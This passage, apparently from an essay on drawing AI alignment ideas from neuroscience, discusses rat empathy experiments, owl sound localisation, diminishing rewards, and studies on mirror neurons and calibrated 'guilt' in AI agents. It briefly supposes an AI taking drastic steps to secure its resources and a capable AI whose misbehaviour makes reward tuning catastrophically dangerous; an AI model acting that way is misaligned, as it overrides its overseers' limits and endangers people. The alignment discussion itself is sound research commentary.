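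Posing two competing answers would be safer than posing one. Jeffress's and von Békésy's models predicted different best ITDs, which helped physiologists interpret the guinea pig results. The same approach could help explain why another animal's distress is unpleasant. Suppose a rat learns from experience that a blue light means a mild shock, then sees the light come on over another rat that makes no sound. The observer should react to the other rat's situation if it uses its own experience to judge how that rat feels, as Byrnes's account suggests, but not if only innate cues such as cries make another rat's distress unpleasant.

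The observer might be afraid of the light, so experimenters would also need to show it the light over an empty cage. A stronger reaction when the cage contained a friendly rat would count against the explanation based only on innate cues. This result would help researchers decide which circuit to look for, though it would not identify the circuit.

Funding could also pull research away from the original question. The Astera Institute has promised more than $600 million over a decade to study how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour (*Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). Astera also supports Byrnes's work, but the new programme's stated focus is not compassion. McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI that is meant to be safe and aligned (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its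 neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Discoveries about the brain could make such systems more capable before anyone knows how to give them suitable goals.

### Using a principle before finding its circuit

Researchers could explore Jeffress's idea before they found the owl's delay lines. His 1956 study of how people hear unnaturally large ITDs came 32 years before that discovery. Engineers can also use the underlying principle without any biology, by cross-correlating the signals from two microphones to find the delay between them. They can then check the computed direction against the actual position of the source.

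Some ideas about rewards might be useful in the same way. Mineault and colleagues note that many of the brain's rewards shrink as an animal gets more of them, while the rewards in conventional AI training do not depend on an internal state such as thirst. Suppose an AI receives a total reward of 10x − x² for obtaining x units of a resource. The first unit adds 9 to its reward, but the sixth subtracts 1, so the AI has no reason to obtain more than five. A developer can test whether this prevents excess without knowing which neurons control thirst. The AI might still take drastic steps to make sure it keeps its five units, so this kind of reward would not be enough to make it safe.

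Other researchers already borrow from social neuroscience. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) draws on mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. It uses a game called Frog and Toad to study when similar patterns emerge in AI.

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) used published measurements of guilt to set how strongly AI agents should weigh harm to others. In a task based on a human experiment, the agents made the safe choice 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for people. They matched people better than selfish agents or agents with a guilt weight of 1 instead of 1.118 did. But many mechanisms could produce a similar percentage, so the match is little evidence that the agents' "guilt" works like the human kind. It also does not show how the agents would behave in a different task.

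Testing a principle this way is safest when mistakes are visible and harmless. Byrnes expects developers to adjust an AI's reward function whenever the AI misbehaves, and he thinks this will become catastrophically dangerous once the AI is capable enough. Developers would therefore need good reasons to trust a powerful AI's reward function before using it.

A confirmed circuit would provide only some of those reasons. Byrnes's biggest worry about copying human social instincts is that they may have good effects only in people, who think at human speed and live in a society where no individual is too powerful. An AI with the same instincts might have neither limit.
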